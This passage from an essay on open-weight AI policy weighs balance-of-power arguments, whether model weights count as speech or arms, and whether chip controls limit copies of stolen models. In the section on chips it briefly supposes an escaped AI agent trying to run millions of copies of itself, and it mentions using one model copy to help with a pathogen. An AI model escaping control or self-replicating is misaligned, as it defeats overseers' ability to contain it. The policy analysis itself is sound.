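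The plan is meant to keep the main political benefit of open models, which is that no single government or company can control them all. Companies would have to publish their research instead of their weights, so anyone with enough chips could build something comparable. The plan's forecast for 2035 is about ten companies in three to six countries, each with at least a quarter of the leader's computing power.

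Alexander sees two weaknesses in this. A government could adopt the ban and ignore the duty to publish research. It could also order foreign companies to block its citizens, and he thinks they would comply. Ten companies are better than one, but a dissident couldn't use any of them if they all obeyed her government. A model on her own laptop would keep working.

The Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (2026) mainly argues that open models are the one kind of AI that lets activists fight authoritarian rule. The events of June made this a practical concern in democracies too, since Legion LegalTech could have carried on if it had built its product on an open model.

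Open models can also help defenders. A hospital can use one to check its own software for flaws without sending the code to an outside company. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, calls a "balance of power" the foundation of safety, because the law-abiding majority would have the same AI as criminals. In Open Forum's *Balance of terror*, David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute compares this to giving very big guns to 8.3 billion people and hoping the good ones shoot better. He points out that strategists found it hard enough to keep the peace between two nuclear powers, and that Zuckerberg himself makes an exception for biology.

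The exception is sensible, and it shows where the balance argument holds. Defenders can use the same model as attackers to find a software flaw, and a repair spreads to millions of machines in days, but nobody can repair human bodies that way. Even in software, a hospital with an old computer system and no security staff may not install the repair for years, however good the free tools are.

Much of the industry opposes restrictions. *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) reports that Nvidia organised an open letter in July defending open weights, which OpenAI and Google signed a few days late and Anthropic did not sign at first or in the following days. All four companies have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, while Anthropic sells access to closed models and has never released an open one. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic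 futures, argued on commercial grounds that open models are "inherently decelerationist" because competition from free models discourages investment at the frontier, though people who want AI to slow down might see that as a reason to support them.

A complete ban on open models seems too broad for the risk, since most are small or well behind the frontier. A ban on publishing models that fail a test for a specific danger would not affect those. But it would still need China's agreement to achieve much, because Chinese companies make most of the best open models and Americans can download them. The American government could forbid American companies to host such models, but Alexander expects this would not be very effective.

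### Are weights speech?

Any American law against publishing weights would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. If weights are speech, requiring a licence to publish them is a prior restraint, the kind of rule that Bernstein defeated in the early stages of his case.

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that model weights mostly aren't protected speech. People read source code and use it to exchange ideas, but nobody can read a trillion numbers, which serve mainly as instructions to a machine. Another essay in Lawfare, an online journal of law and national security, argues that language models are "pure speech" because they are models of human expression. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a position in between. It argues that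 when ChatGPT names Paul as the best Beatle, nobody at OpenAI is saying so, which makes the answer hard to treat as the company's speech. But it does not claim that every law on weights or outputs would be constitutional.

Rozenshtein's distinction is persuasive for most releases, because a company that publishes weights usually wants people to use the model, not read the weights. But researchers do study weights to learn how models work, and a court might protect publication for that purpose. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not weights. They still classify restrictions on open release as an administrative prior restraint, so they expect a constitutional challenge either way.

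If they are right about algorithms, Plan A's measures to slow algorithmic progress would be hard to enforce through limits on what researchers publish. Its ban on open weights would be easier to defend, especially if the law regulated the training run rather than the weights file. But a company could train a closed model and release its weights later, so the law would have to cover publication at some point.

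*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, October 2026) says that the question is unsettled and that lawmakers should build First Amendment protections into any licensing system regardless. The Supreme Court described such protections in a 1965 film censorship case. The censor must decide quickly, go to court to stop a film, and prove that the law forbids it, and the court must also rule promptly. A law on weights could easily copy all of this, except that a judge would have to understand the test results. It would at least prevent a repeat of June, when the government stopped a product by letter and no court ever ruled on it.

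### Is AI an arm?

The newsletter Open Source Defense argues that people should have a right to create, sell, buy and own AI, as they do with guns. It considers free speech the wrong argument for this right. It says the Second Amendment fits better as technology becomes more dangerous, because the amendment is based on the idea that dangerous things should be in many hands and that the good uses will outweigh the bad.

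This reply to Noah Smith is unusual because it agrees that AI is a weapon but draws the opposite conclusion. It is hard to defend legally, though. In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), the Supreme Court protected weapons in common use for lawful purposes and left room to ban "dangerous and unusual" ones. To win Second Amendment protection, an AI system would therefore have to count as a weapon, but not as a dangerous and unusual one. A chatbot with a billion users is in common use, but few judges would call it a weapon. A model built to break into computers is much more like a weapon, but it is also much more likely to count as dangerous and unusual.

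The argument may still have political force. Gun owners already resist registration because they fear confiscation, and many would see the same danger in a register of AI users. The Texas ruling on kits suggests that, if a court ever accepted that some AI is an arm, the right might extend to people who make their own.

### A copy still needs chips

Copies may matter less than all this implies. A stolen rifle works anywhere, but a file of weights is useless without computers to run it. If governments track advanced chips, they might not need to track the files.

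This depends on how many chips a copy needs. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and costs about $40,000. A model's owner can store each weight less precisely to save space, usually with some loss of quality. For a model with a trillion weights, the minimum needed just to hold it is:

| Storage per weight | Size of the model | H100 chips | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bytes | 2 terabytes | 25 | $1 million |
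| One byte | 1 terabyte | 13 | $520,000 |
| Half a byte | 500 gigabytes | 7 | $280,000 |

A working system needs somewhat more memory than this to hold the text it is processing, but a criminal gang could still afford the chips, or rent them by the hour for far less. The smugglers used replica servers to hide thousands of chips from American inspectors, so a dozen chips in a basement could also go undetected. Plan A's auditors expect to miss 1.5% of AI chips, which would be enough to run a great many copies.

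Controlling chips is far more useful against large operations. A government that stole a frontier model would need hundreds of thousands of chips to give it to every office and laboratory in the country, and so would a company that wanted to sell it to the public. An escaped agent that tried to run millions of copies of itself would have the same problem. Training the next model takes even more computing power, so a thief who can't get chips can't replace the stolen model as it slowly falls behind newer ones.

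However, one copy may be enough for the kind of misuse Smith fears. A person who wants help with a pathogen needs a few weeks of good answers, which a single rack of chips can provide.

The protection is also getting weaker. Alexander estimates that the price of running AI falls by about 98% a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 million today would cost $20,000 in a year and $400 in two. Shooting News Weekly's *The Authoritarian Mind*, a gun-rights article against AI licensing, concedes that a big data centre is currently about as hard to hide as a large illegal gun factory. It predicts that cheaper computing will remove that difficulty, as 3D printing did for guns. That may take only a few years for running a model as capable as today's, but it could take much longer for training the most advanced models, because the leading companies keep spending more and anyone copying them has to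 keep up.
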